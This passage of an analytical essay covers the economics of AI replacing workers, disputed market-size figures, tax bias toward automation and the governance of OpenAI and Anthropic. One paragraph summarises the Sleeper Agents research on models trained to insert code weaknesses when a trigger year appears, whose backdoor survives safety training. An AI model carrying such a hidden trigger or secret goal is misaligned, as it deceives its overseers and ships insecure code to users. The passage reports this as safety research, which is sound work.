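|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2 | $8 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 95% | $2 | $8 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 99% | $2 | $8 | $0.50 | $10.50 |

Even the 80% system saves the buyer more than half of the original $50. At that stage the buyer mainly wants a more accurate model, since each extra percentage point saves another 50 cents. At 99%, better accuracy can save at most another 50 cents. Checking costs $8, about three quarters of the bill, so the next large saving has to come from a system that nobody needs to check.

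Without the check, one task in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed. With these numbers, dropping the check saves money if an unnoticed failure costs less than $850 on average, or less than $90 with the 80% system. A shop might accept that risk for product descriptions, but a hospital would not accept it for drug doses.

A developer can also charge more for autonomy. A buyer who now spends $10.50 per task, including checking, would pay up to $10.50 for a flawless run that needed no check, more than five times the old price of $2. Without checks, the number of tasks would also no longer depend on the number of staff. If checking and doing the work cost the same per hour, one employee supervising the 99% system can complete about six times as many tasks as before, and greater accuracy would not raise that number much further while each task still needs checking.

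### What the market-size figures count

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus seems at first to make the wage-bill argument. In it, SpaceX wrote that it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", worth $28.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) breaks this down into $370 billion for space, $1.6 trillion for connectivity and $26.5 trillion for AI. Most of the AI figure, $22.7 trillion, is for enterprise applications, meaning AI that businesses would use. The rest is $2.4 trillion for infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising.

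Cape Fear Advisors, however, traced the $22.7 trillion to an estimate of the whole digital economy, not of wages, by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. That estimate covers economic activity that relies on or is enabled by digital technology, including online shopping, streaming subscriptions, card payments and telecommunications. If the firm is right, the stated market for SpaceX's business software includes all of this activity. The firm says the $22.7 trillion is 16 to 20 times conventional forecasts for that kind of software.

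The original estimate is rather uncertain. The Guardian Nigeria's *Countries rallied to cybersecurity as digital economy targets 9.5% growth* puts it at $28 trillion for 2026 and attributes it to survey respondents' outlook. SpaceX excluded China and Russia from its calculations, which may explain why its figure is lower.

Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion for the work of lawyers, accountants, programmers and other knowledge workers, about a third of world output, is much more relevant to the argument. It is still not quite the total these workers are paid, because employers normally hope to get more value from people's work than they pay for it.

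Anthropic also avoided saying that it would take over this work. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, it says AI could make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive" and describes its "near-term opportunity" as expanding the value of their work. Read literally, this describes augmentation, but only in the near term, and the founders of Mechanize would say the same about that period. Anthropic also sells to employers and is about to sell shares to the public, so it has good reasons not to talk about mass replacement. The wording therefore doesn't show which outcome Anthropic eventually expects. Anthropic also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have an economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, but that total accumulates over several years and can't be compared directly with the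 yearly $40 trillion.

Many analysts regard such numbers as marketing. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called SpaceX's estimate "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). When the press reported in August that Anthropic would claim more than $30 trillion, newsletter writer Fred Hickey called the figure "nonsense" that helps Wall Street extract money from unwitting investors. Dina (2026) noted in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that 191 listed American technology companies together took in $2.4 trillion last year. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would treat the number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts, while individual investors would be more likely to take it at face value.

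Past filings support the sceptics. Uber claimed a $5.7 trillion market in 2019, which one commentator said would amount to essentially every journey made in 175 countries, including public transport. Amazon made the opposite mistake in 1997 when it described its opportunity as the $90 billion book trade, according to Axios. SpaceX acknowledged in its risk factors that its estimates "may prove to be inaccurate". The American securities regulator can object to exaggerated claims, but Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, thought it very unlikely to do so in SpaceX's case.

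These objections show that the figures are useless as forecasts of revenue. According to Mowshowitz's review of its prospectus, Anthropic took in $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, less than a tenth of one per cent of $40 trillion. The wage-bill argument can still hold, because it requires only that payrolls be much larger than software budgets, and they are. But the figures are poor evidence that either company has organised its research around replacing workers. A company can put the value of human labour in a prospectus simply because it is the largest number available.

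### Macrohard and the "human emulators"

xAI has at least one project that does aim at the office worker fairly directly. Musk announced Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, in August 2025. He reasoned that software companies make no physical hardware, so AI should in principle be able to simulate them entirely. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is developing it with Tesla.

The phrase "human emulators" comes from a January 2026 podcast interview with Sulaiman Ghori, then an engineer at xAI, who meant software that looks at a screen and operates the keyboard and mouse as an employee would. SpaceX's prospectus describes the project, Macrohard, less starkly, as both a substitute and a tool. According to Electrek (2026), the company calls it a platform for "fully emulating digital workflows and augmenting human operation of computers", covering everything from coding to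 the management of entire business processes. Electrek described the disclosure as "ambitious claims, zero details".

An emulator of this kind needs to resemble a person only in how it uses a computer. This is commercially attractive because a business could install it without replacing its existing software. In his *‘tech economics’ directory*, Gwern blames the slow pace of automation on companies that are "so hardwired to use humans as the basic building block" that they have to be rethought before they can benefit. As an example of the absurd results in companies that haven't been rethought, he gives robotic process automation, older software that clicks through screens designed for clerks. Macrohard, as Ghori described it, would be a far more capable version of the same thing. It might therefore sell quickly but still be a clumsy way to get the work done.

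Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reports that SpaceX put $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion in capital spending into AI in 2025, and that its AI unit's $6.4 billion operating loss was larger than the profit from its satellite internet service. Spending on this scale suggests a real commitment to AI in general, but not necessarily to enterprise applications. Cape Fear Advisors found no capital spending assigned to those applications in the prospectus, and put current revenue from them at about zero.

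SpaceX's AI unit may get its most dependable income from a competitor, Anthropic. Under an agreement signed in May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power once the service is fully running. This comes to about $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the whole AI unit earned in 2025. SpaceX also told investors that it would send engineers to work alongside customers and help their employees adopt AI, a service that depends on those customers continuing to employ people.

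### From a large prize to a full substitute

Developers could earn large sums from paid work without replacing anyone completely. In the illustration above, a perfect system would save the buyer $48 on each $50 task. The 80% system saves $30 even with a person checking everything, and the 99% system saves $39.50, or 82% of the $48. If real jobs are at all similar, a developer could stop well short of autonomy and still offer customers most of the benefit.

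Investors' expectations don't obviously require full substitutes either. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which is about one per cent of the $40 trillion. The company's value has since roughly doubled, so the share might now be nearer two per cent. A tool that made knowledge workers five per cent more productive could in principle generate that much revenue if employers paid the developer a good part of the gain.

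The founders of Mechanize can reasonably answer that going from $10.50 to $2 cuts the buyer's remaining cost by about four fifths, and that a firm will struggle if its competitors have made that cut and it hasn't. This pressure must vary by trade. It should be strong in high-volume work where mistakes do little harm, and much weaker where the law requires a qualified person to sign, since the buyer then pays for that person's check however good the system becomes.

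How much developers can earn also depends on what they can charge. Suppose the $2 in the illustration is close to what it costs a developer to run the system. If several developers offer equally good systems, they will undercut each other until the price is not much above $2. Brunicki expects some of this price pressure to come from industry-specific models built on cheap open-source systems. At a price of about $2, the developer receives only that much of the $50 that used to go to an employee, and the other $48 goes to the buyer and perhaps the buyer's own customers. At the same ratio, $40 trillion of knowledge work would bring all developers together $1.6 trillion a year, about 45 times Anthropic's recent annual revenue. The total could be higher, because cheaper work might lead people to order much more of it.

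Prices do not seem to have fallen that far yet. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. According to Mint, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. That spending presumably covers both training new models and running existing ones.

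Falling prices would reduce what developers earn from full substitutes, but all of them would still have to keep trying to build one. If two developers each charge $2 for a run, and only the first developer's run needs $8.50 of checking, the buyer pays $10.50 for the first and $2 for the second. Even if the first developer gave its product away, the buyer would still pay less by choosing the second. The first developer would therefore need an autonomous system to stay in business, even if nobody made much money from selling one.

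## The view that incentives push too far toward replacing people

Some economists agree with the founders of Mechanize that companies have strong incentives to replace people, but think those incentives are stronger than the benefits justify. They argue that taxes, researchers' habits and costs that fall on outsiders often lead companies to replace workers when helping them would create more value. If they are right, governments could change what developers build by changing the incentives, which the Mechanize essay treats as close to impossible.

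### The Turing Trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson coined the phrase "Turing Trap". *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) begins with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine succeeds if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. He argues that thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs have since taken human intelligence as their target, whether or not they say so. He calls this target "human-like" rather than "human-level" AI because intelligence has many dimensions. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has a better short-term memory.

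A machine that copies what a worker does is a substitute for that worker, so the employer needs the worker less and can pay less. If the machine instead lets the worker do something new, the worker becomes more valuable to the employer, who will pay far more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel.

Brynjolfsson also draws on economic research about contracts, according to which whoever controls an asset essential to a business can demand both money and a say in decisions. A skilled employee's knowledge is such an asset, and an employer can't separate it from the employee. But once a company has captured that knowledge in software, it can own, copy and sell it.

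The trap is political. A fully automated economy could in principle provide everyone with a generous income, but people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position to defend that income if the machines' owners changed their minds. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists recommended compensating the workers who lost out, but by his account the winners went back on the bargain once they had gained power.

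He argues that researchers, executives and policymakers all favour automation too much relative to augmentation. He doesn't oppose automation itself, which raises productivity and often takes over dangerous or dull work.

Tasks that people already do make convenient projects for researchers because they are known to be possible and useful. Researchers have no such assurance about a task that neither people nor machines have ever done. Philosophers also spent decades listing things that computers would never do, and engineers took the lists as a challenge.

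Executives can give one task to a machine without reorganising anything else, then compare the results. Wages are the largest cost in almost every company, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

Policymakers add to the incentive to replace workers by taxing labor more heavily than capital. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

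Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives to replace people are stronger than they should be, because an employer who lays people off does not bear the harm to their families and towns. Companies also underinvest in training, since an employee can take new skills to a competitor.

He also thinks executives misjudge where the value lies. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless clay pots and free cart repairs, but their medicine would still have been incense and chanting. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Amazon, likewise, did not get rich by replacing cashiers in existing bookshops with robots.

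The Greek example is a stronger argument against AI that copies people than against AI that surpasses them. A system that outperformed every scientist could invent new medicines and still leave scientists with little to do, and several developers describe roughly such systems. Brynjolfsson wants new benchmarks that reward AI-powered systems for doing what humans cannot do alone, but a machine that needed no humans could also score well on them.

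He also argues that whole jobs are very hard to automate. A radiologist's job, for example, includes 27 tasks, among them reading mammograms and comforting worried patients. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study dates from 2018, well before today's models, so it is better evidence of how varied jobs are than of what AI can now do.

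### Displacement, new tasks and so-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a more formal account of when automation harms workers. They treat production as a list of tasks, ordered from least to greatest by the advantage people have over machines. Machines do the tasks up to some point on the list and people do the rest, and automation moves that point further along.

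Automating a task affects workers in two ways. They lose the task, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement, but production also gets cheaper, so companies may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Technology may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, as aircraft created the job of pilot. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), such tasks always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. The two economists attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer the new tasks from industry data instead of counting them, so the split between these causes depends on their model.

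The economic gain from automation is roughly the cost-weighted share of tasks affected, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Share of tasks automated | Cost saving on those tasks | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

If machines take over a fifth of the work but prices hardly fall, customers have little reason to buy more, and companies have little reason to hire people for other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Self-checkout machines are a common example, since shoppers do much of the scanning that cashiers used to do.

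The rule counts savings on existing work but leaves out new products, which Brynjolfsson considers the main source of value. In 2024 Acemoglu used the rule to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. He assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and save 14.4% on each, for a total gain of about 0.66%. His savings figure came from early experiments with chatbots in writing and customer support, so it is probably too low for agents that can now work alone for hours.

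A company will automate a task if doing so lowers its own costs even slightly. For tasks barely worth automating, the saving is close to zero, so preventing their automation would cost the economy very little. The displaced workers, however, can lose a great deal. Studies of American workers who lost their jobs put the lasting fall in their earnings at between 5% and 25%.

The argument has much less force when AI is drastically cheaper than a person. In the earlier illustration of checking costs, AI cut the cost of a task by 79% with a human check and by 96% without one, savings too large to call so-so. The employee might still lose the job, but the economy as a whole would clearly gain, so the objection would then be Brynjolfsson's, about who holds power and who gets the money. So-so automation better describes a support chatbot that saves a company a little on staff while its customers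 spend twenty minutes trying to reach a human, time the company leaves out when it counts its savings.

### What taxes add

Taxes can make even wasteful automation profitable. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated how much the US tax system adds to the cost of using labour and capital. Their main estimate for labour is 25.5%, or 33.5% if they also count the benefits people lose when they take a job. For equipment and software, the rate fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s, then to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Summaries of the research use slightly different figures. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, for example, puts the labour rate above 28.5%.

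Suppose a person uses $100 of resources to do a job, and a machine uses $105 to do it equally well. Society would do better to employ the person. But with a 28% tax on labour and a 5% tax on the machine, a company pays $128 for the person and $110.25 for the machine, so it picks the machine. It would do so even if the machine used $121 of resources. If the government taxed both at 15%, the company would pay $115 for the person or $120.75 for the machine, and would employ the person.

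The example is simplified because a tax on capital applies to the return from owning a machine, not to depreciation, which makes up much of the machine's yearly cost. By the paper's figures for software, a 5% tax would add less than 1% to the yearly cost, so the company would pay about $106. If anything, the example understates how cheap the machine looks.

About half of the fall in taxes on equipment and software came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of a machine sooner. Under the most generous version, a company can deduct the full price in the first year instead of spreading it over the machine's life, and if it borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest. A company that did both in 2011 could end up with a subsidy of roughly a tenth of the return, based on the paper's approximate formula and average tax rates.

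In the economists' model, the best policy would tax labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%, whereas labour is now taxed more heavily than capital. This change would raise employment by 4% and cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. But the welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38% rise in consumption, partly because the extra work takes time people could have spent on something else. So if the estimates are right, the tax bias reduces employment much more than it reduces overall welfare.

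Economists usually defend low taxes on capital by arguing that taxes sharply reduce investment but have little effect on how much people work. According to BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology*, Acemoglu and his co-authors reply that capital and labour are about equally sensitive to taxes. Much of their case depends on this claim, because the best tax on capital would be lower if capital were much more sensitive than labour.

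Other critics focus on what happens to workers. ITIF's *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), a technology policy think tank's response to an MIT report on the same subject, argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the self-checkout example ignores the useful work a cashier can do when no longer needed at the till. That is a good point about any particular shop, but Acemoglu and Restrepo could reply that their historical data show too few new tasks appearing to make up for the lost ones.

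The estimates are also old. The full first-year deduction began to shrink in 2023, and Congress restored it in 2025. More importantly for AI, a business that rents a model by the token does not own the equipment that runs it. It deducts its usage fees as an ordinary expense, as it does wages, so the equipment rules help the owners of data centres more directly than their customers. But the customer still counts the taxes on the clerk's wages when comparing the clerk with the model, so a developer can charge more for a system that replaces the clerk than it could if wages were untaxed. This gives the developer an extra reason to build one.

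### The Turing Transformation

The University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb dispute the idea that copying human skills tends to hurt workers. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), they argue that automating one person's scarce skill can make many other people more capable.

Their clearest example is the London taxi driver. Most drivers studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and fifteen years ago nobody could match them. Digital maps then gave the same skill to anyone with a phone. The maps imitated something people already did, and taxi drivers' pay fell. But maps and an app to find passengers also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone, though often part-time.

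The economists' model divides a job into a part that needs a scarce skill and a part that most people can do. In an example with invented figures, one specialist does both parts and produces $200 of output a day. Four other workers cannot do the skilled part well enough to be hired, so they each earn $120 a day elsewhere. When a machine takes over the skilled part, each of the five can produce $300 a day, of which $120 goes to the machine's supplier.

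If employers compete for workers, everyone can now earn $180 a day. The specialist who used to earn the full $200 loses $20, and the other four each gain $60. The five workers' combined pay rises from $680 to $900.

The result changes if all five workers are specialists. Together they could earn up to $1,000 without the machine, but only $900 with it. An employer may not need to install the machine to lower their pay. It could threaten to use the machine and pay people $120, which would leave a profit of $60 per worker, and so push a specialist's pay down to about $140. This case is a Turing Trap, and it differs from the first only in how common the skill was.

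The supplier's price matters just as much. In the first case, if the supplier raised its fee from $120 to $180, each worker would be left with $120. The four would be no better off than before, the specialist would have lost $80, and the supplier would have taken the whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI may have enough market power to do this. Competition between developers threatens their profits, but it would protect the workers in this example.

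Medicine could follow the first pattern. Diagnosis is perhaps the main skill that sets doctors apart. The United States has about 3 million jobs for registered nurses but only 760,000 for physicians and surgeons. Reliable AI diagnosis might lower doctors' pay and let nurses do more valuable work, if the law allowed it. There is some data on translation: when eBay introduced machine translation, exports by its sellers rose by 17.5%, though professional translators presumably did not benefit.

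Agrawal and colleagues also point to technologies that augmented people and still increased inequality. Computers and the internet did things that no person could do. They helped highly educated workers most, while computers displaced many bookkeepers and clerks. An engineer who tries to extend human abilities can therefore harm the middle class more than one who copies an expensive expert.

The argument made by Agrawal and colleagues depends on machines leaving some of the work to people. Uber drivers gained from digital maps because the cars still needed drivers, but driverless taxis, which already carry passengers in several American cities, do not. Agrawal and colleagues are probably right when an AI system supplies one rare skill cheaply, demand for the work can grow, and many people can do the rest of the job. Brynjolfsson is probably right when the skill is already common, demand is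 limited, or the system soon learns the rest of the job.

Human-level performance is an ambiguous research goal because the same research programme might spread opportunity for some years and then take it away. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that engineers should identify the skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that make those skills more widely available. Anthropic, which measures its models against top experts, could claim to be doing this. But a system that met the company's definition of Powerful AI would leave ordinary workers few cognitive tasks of their own.

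### What governments and workers could do

Acemoglu and his co-authors would prefer to correct the taxes on labour and capital directly. If that is politically impossible, they propose an extra tax on capital used in tasks where people have the advantage. At their preferred rate of 10.15%, a company would automate a further task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. The tax would prevent the automation that saves 2% in the table above, but not automation that saves 79%. They estimate that it would raise employment by 1.14%. They also argue that if companies develop automation at the expense of inventions that help workers, governments should redirect research even when taxes on labour and capital are ideal.

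That argument applies most directly to developers. In a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson called for public funding of research into AI that complements people, more equal taxes on labor and capital, and limits on the surveillance of workers. In Acemoglu's classroom example, developers could automate grading, or they could build a system that helps a teacher adapt a lesson to each student in real time, which would make good teachers more valuable.

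*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) examines how companies organise people and AI together, and argues that institutional arrangements affect whether AI complements people or replaces them. It also observes that Acemoglu has mostly treated AI as an input to production and not as an agent that makes decisions. If AI can act as an agent, the new tasks it creates may not provide work for people. Earlier machines created new kinds of work that people had to do because the machines could not learn it, but a capable enough agent might learn a new task as quickly as a person could.

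Steering research is also difficult because nobody can reliably tell in advance which inventions will augment people. Brynjolfsson concedes that government officials are unlikely to be able to, because most technologies augment people in some ways and replace them in others, and much depends on how people use them. He therefore prefers broad incentives, such as equal taxes on labour and capital, more support for low-paid workers and subsidies for training. He compares these to a carbon tax, which doesn't require anyone to choose the best kind of clean energy.

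The objection is more damaging to the automation tax, since officials would have to decide which tasks it covered. Public research funding is somewhere in between. A funding agency can't predict everything that will come of a classroom assistant, but it can try one out with teachers before paying for a larger version. (Computers would probably have passed such a trial.)

Giving workers a say avoids some of the guesswork, because they can judge a system by what it does in their own workplace. Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book *Power and Progress* argued for stronger worker organisations. That year, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI but lets them use it if the studio agrees. But workers who already have jobs may protect a scarce skill at the expense of people who lack it. London's taxi drivers, for example, would have had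 good reason to vote against digital maps, and the people who later found work because of those maps would not have had a vote.

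## The view that revenue serves a mission that came first

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all committed to building very capable AI before they had anything to sell, so payrolls and tax rates cannot explain why they set out to build general intelligence. They say they took money from customers and investors later, because the research had become too expensive to fund any other way. If so, a rich enough donor could have paid for the same research, and revenue explains how fast the developers move more than what they are trying to build.

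### Aims older than the products

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence two years earlier. The company's best-known early result, a program that learned to play old Atari games, had no market. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million or more. Hassabis has explained the sale mainly as a way to get computing power without spending his time raising money.

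Google then paid for the research for years. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, according to its British accounts, and its parent company waived a debt of £1.1 billion. Paying customers can't have set DeepMind's goals in that period, because it had almost none outside Google. But Google may still have had a commercial reason to accept the losses, since it would own a valuable technology if the research succeeded.

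OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It sold nothing until June 2020. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, two years before releasing Claude. Dario Amodei's motives seem to predate both companies. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he says that as a teenager during the dot-com boom he had no interest in writing websites and wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth". His father died of a disease that later became curable, and Amodei gives this as one reason he wants AI to speed up medicine.

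The dates are good evidence that these founders did not invent their aims to please customers, but weaker evidence that money had no influence on the choice of aims, because many people had ambitions for AI that never attracted billions. The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out in 2000 to build superhuman AI. It had no product, stayed small and ended up campaigning against the technology. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had missions that investors were willing to fund. Even if their founders were sincere, investors could still have determined which sincere founders got to train frontier models.

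### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion, but the company says it received only about $130.5 million in donations. That would cover about two and a half days of its research and development spending at the 2025 rate. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

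OpenAI needed billions of dollars because of the method it chose. Its researchers had come to believe that much larger models, trained with much more computing power, would be much more capable, and they wanted to build them before anyone else did. A university department can study intelligence for a few million dollars a year, but it cannot train a frontier model on that budget. The cost of training therefore justifies seeking revenue only to the extent that there is good reason to be at the frontier.

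Anthropic's founders make that case on grounds of safety. They believe that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as theory, according to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. The article describes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, planning a version of Claude with a secret goal so that his colleagues could see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. In a related 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models, so researchers who had only small models would have underestimated the problem.

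That is a good reason to work with large models, but it doesn't show that the researchers' employer has to sell them. A public laboratory with access to someone else's model could have run the same experiment. Anthropic's founders would probably answer that outsiders seldom get that access, and that rivals ignore a laboratory with no products. Big Technology reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's commercial weight will help him influence the rest of the industry.

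Developers also say that they learn from selling. When OpenAI began charging for access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, it said that sales would help pay for research and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. Its staff had worried a good deal about political disinformation. In a review two years later, they described catching people who used GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, and admitted that they had not expected so much of this. They might have learned the same thing from a free release, so this is a weak reason to charge for access. Paying customers do help developers find some other problems, because an insurer that runs its claims through a model will complain about errors that a casual user would never notice.

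### What OpenAI's non-profit could and could not do

In 2019 OpenAI created a company under its non-profit so that it could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, whose directors controlled the company and owed their duty to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

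The directors used their control in November 2023 to dismiss Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, and no court or shareholder overruled them, but they could not make engineers stay without him. Many of those engineers were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

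A year later OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, it agreed to leave the non-profit in control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, the directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model.

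On paper, this is a stronger safety power than most companies have given anyone. But its effect depends on who holds it, and at the start nearly the same people sat on both boards. It also covers only safety and security, so the committee would have no obvious grounds to object if OpenAI abandoned an unprofitable line of research for a profitable one.

OpenAI also abolished the cap on investors' returns. Under the old rules the non-profit received everything above the cap, which might have been very little if OpenAI became only a large and successful company. The non-profit now owns about a quarter of the company whatever its value, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It is better off under the new terms if OpenAI has ordinary success, but more of the money would go to investors if AGI creates wealth on a scale no company has ever seen, which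 is the outcome OpenAI's founders designed the cap for.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft made its research goal, AGI, a contract term. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI confirmed this on its website and said that its board would decide when it had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep investors from owning AGI if OpenAI built it.

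| Period | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | The Charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to AGI and later systems |
| 2023 to October 2025 (press reports) | The Charter's definition, and separately the ability to earn about $100bn in profit | OpenAI's board for the first; Microsoft had to agree to the second | Microsoft's rights to later systems |
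| October 2025 to April 2026 | A contractual definition, unpublished | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel | Revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for developers, and its rights to research methods |
| Since 27 April 2026 | None that affects payments | Nobody | Nothing the companies have announced |

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the $100 billion test. The Information reported it in December 2024 from documents it had seen, and Wired later described it as a standard for "sufficient AGI" that the companies added in 2023. According to The Information, $100 billion was the total profit that OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The test therefore marked when those investors would have received their full return, regardless of what the technology could do.

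A $100 billion profit threshold makes little sense as a measure of intelligence. Google's parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A system that could do nearly all paid work might fall short of the threshold if competition from equally good systems drove prices down. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is at least based on what a machine can do.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's licence to models and products until 2032 and included models built after AGI, so the clause no longer served its original purpose from 2019. Its remaining effects were mostly financial. The press has put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of revenue, which would be $2 billion for a quarter like OpenAI's latest. OpenAI would have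 had a large financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, which is presumably why they wanted a panel.

The panel's role did not last long. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Willison (2026), a software developer, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*, the companies did not disclose the limit. Microsoft no longer has an exclusive licence, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider.

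The old clause almost certainly limited Microsoft's rights. iClarified (2026) describes it this way, which matches what OpenAI published. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* instead describes it as Microsoft's right to terminate the agreement once OpenAI achieved AGI.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, both companies presented the April terms as clearer and more predictable. They are, and a company preparing to sell shares would find it hard to explain a contract that changed when its researchers made a discovery. The revision removed what was left of a safeguard for the mission, but it also removed OpenAI's financial reason to call a product AGI prematurely. The revision doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers changed what they were working on.

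### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic relies on three devices at once, and they protect against different people.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation mainly protects its directors from shareholders. Anthropic explains on its prospectus cover that the directors must weigh profit, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. It also warns that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for that purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* But Delaware law leaves the balancing largely to the directors. Only shareholders can sue over it, not the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need a combined stake of at least 2% or $2 million, whichever is less. The board would be fairly secure in court if it turned down profit for safety, or if it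 chose profit over safety and recorded sensible reasons.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, can put pressure on management. The Tech Portal reports that it elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees choose their own successors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so and replace any who refused.

The Trust can lose even that power by neglecting to fill a seat. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October. The Trust therefore lacked its majority for about five months, with three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and under the rules then in force the chief executive could normally break a tie.

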